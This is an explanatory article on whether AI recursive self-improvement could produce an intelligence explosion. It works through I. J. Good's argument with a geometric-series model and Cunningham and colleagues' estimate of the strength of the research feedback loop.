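Both companies measured themselves and chose what to publish. They also have reasons to appear ahead, though OpenAI's figure for human intervention is unflattering. The rate at which models improve would be independent evidence, since it should rise if AI is speeding up research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that whether progress had sped up depended on the index. Outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on the existing trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but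 on Anthropic's own version it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and long tasks, so part of the acceleration may be limited to them.

### Good's argument

The belief that self-improvement could run away is older than any of these systems. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* quotes a 1965 passage in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

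The argument establishes that each machine could build a better one. It doesn't establish how much better. Suppose that an initial improvement of 1 unit lets the system find a further improvement of f units, which leads to another of f², and so on. The total is

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f), if f is less than 1

With f = 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Each machine is better than the one before, as Good said, but there is no intelligence explosion because the gains never add up to more than 2.

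| f | First 3 gains | First 10 gains | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | no limit |

Growth continues indefinitely only if f is 1 or more, and early gains are a poor guide to whether it is. After three rounds, a process that will level off at 10 has reached 2.7, while one that will keep growing forever has reached 3.3. Measurements of AI progress are probably too rough to distinguish the two.

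Growth also depends on how long each round takes. With f = 1.1 and one round a year, each year's gain is 10 per cent larger than the last, so intelligence grows fast but never becomes infinite by a certain date. If each round took half as long as the one before, the rounds would last 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of a round rapidly approaches zero. Any step with a minimum duration, such as a training run that always takes a month, would rule that out, but growth could still be fast enough to be alarming.

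As a defender of Good could point out, a machine better than every researcher would probably find improvements faster at first than people do now. But each further improvement may take more work as the easy ideas run out. In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has needed more and more research. A machine could be far more intelligent than its designers and still face problems whose difficulty grows faster than its intelligence.

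### How strong is the loop?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate a quantity very similar to f. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because its meaning varies so much. As two of them explain in a note published by METR (2026), some writers apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model's, and others only to fully autonomous development. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in the number of researchers, the supply of computing power or any other outside input.

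They follow a small improvement around the loop. It begins as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which triples when developers can train an equally good model with a third of the computing. Greater efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the three links:

capability gained from efficiency × research effort gained from capability × efficiency gained from research

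If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1 per cent, the product is above 1 and progress accelerates by itself.

For the first link, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with computing. Tripling efficiency would add about 7 points. For the last link they use 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The middle link must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so that switch would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 per cent.

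To estimate the actual figure, they take Anthropic's poll at face value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, each point was worth

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9 per cent. That is below 15, so the loop does not yet sustain itself. In the terms of the series, f is about 0.6, and feedback would make an outside improvement somewhat more than twice as large. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

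The 9 per cent figure is an average over the whole period, so later points may have been worth more than the threshold. If the first eight points brought no benefit and the last eight brought all of it, each of the last eight brought a gain of 19 per cent (4^(1/8) ≈ 1.19), which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to rise, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

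The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in one of the listed estimates, the last link becomes about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. If it grows 2.5-fold, as in another, the threshold rises to 18 per cent. The METR note calls the calculation "very loose" and says that a rapid and extended acceleration cannot be ruled out.

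A loop that is strong enough today can also weaken. If AI can improve only some of the procedures that training depends on, the others will limit the gain, just as the rest of the work on a software release limits the gain from writing code faster. Shortages of computing power for experiments, or of good data, could also limit it. But more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and the calculation doesn't include this effect.

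Cunningham and colleagues think that narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate than broad ones, at least in the near term. Much depends on whether a computer can check the results, as with the uneven abilities of existing models. An AI system might improve rapidly at optimising code, and perhaps at mathematics, while its other abilities changed much more slowly. The gap could also close suddenly. A narrow system searching for a better score might discover how to learn from very few examples and update its own weights while in use, which would help with nearly everything.
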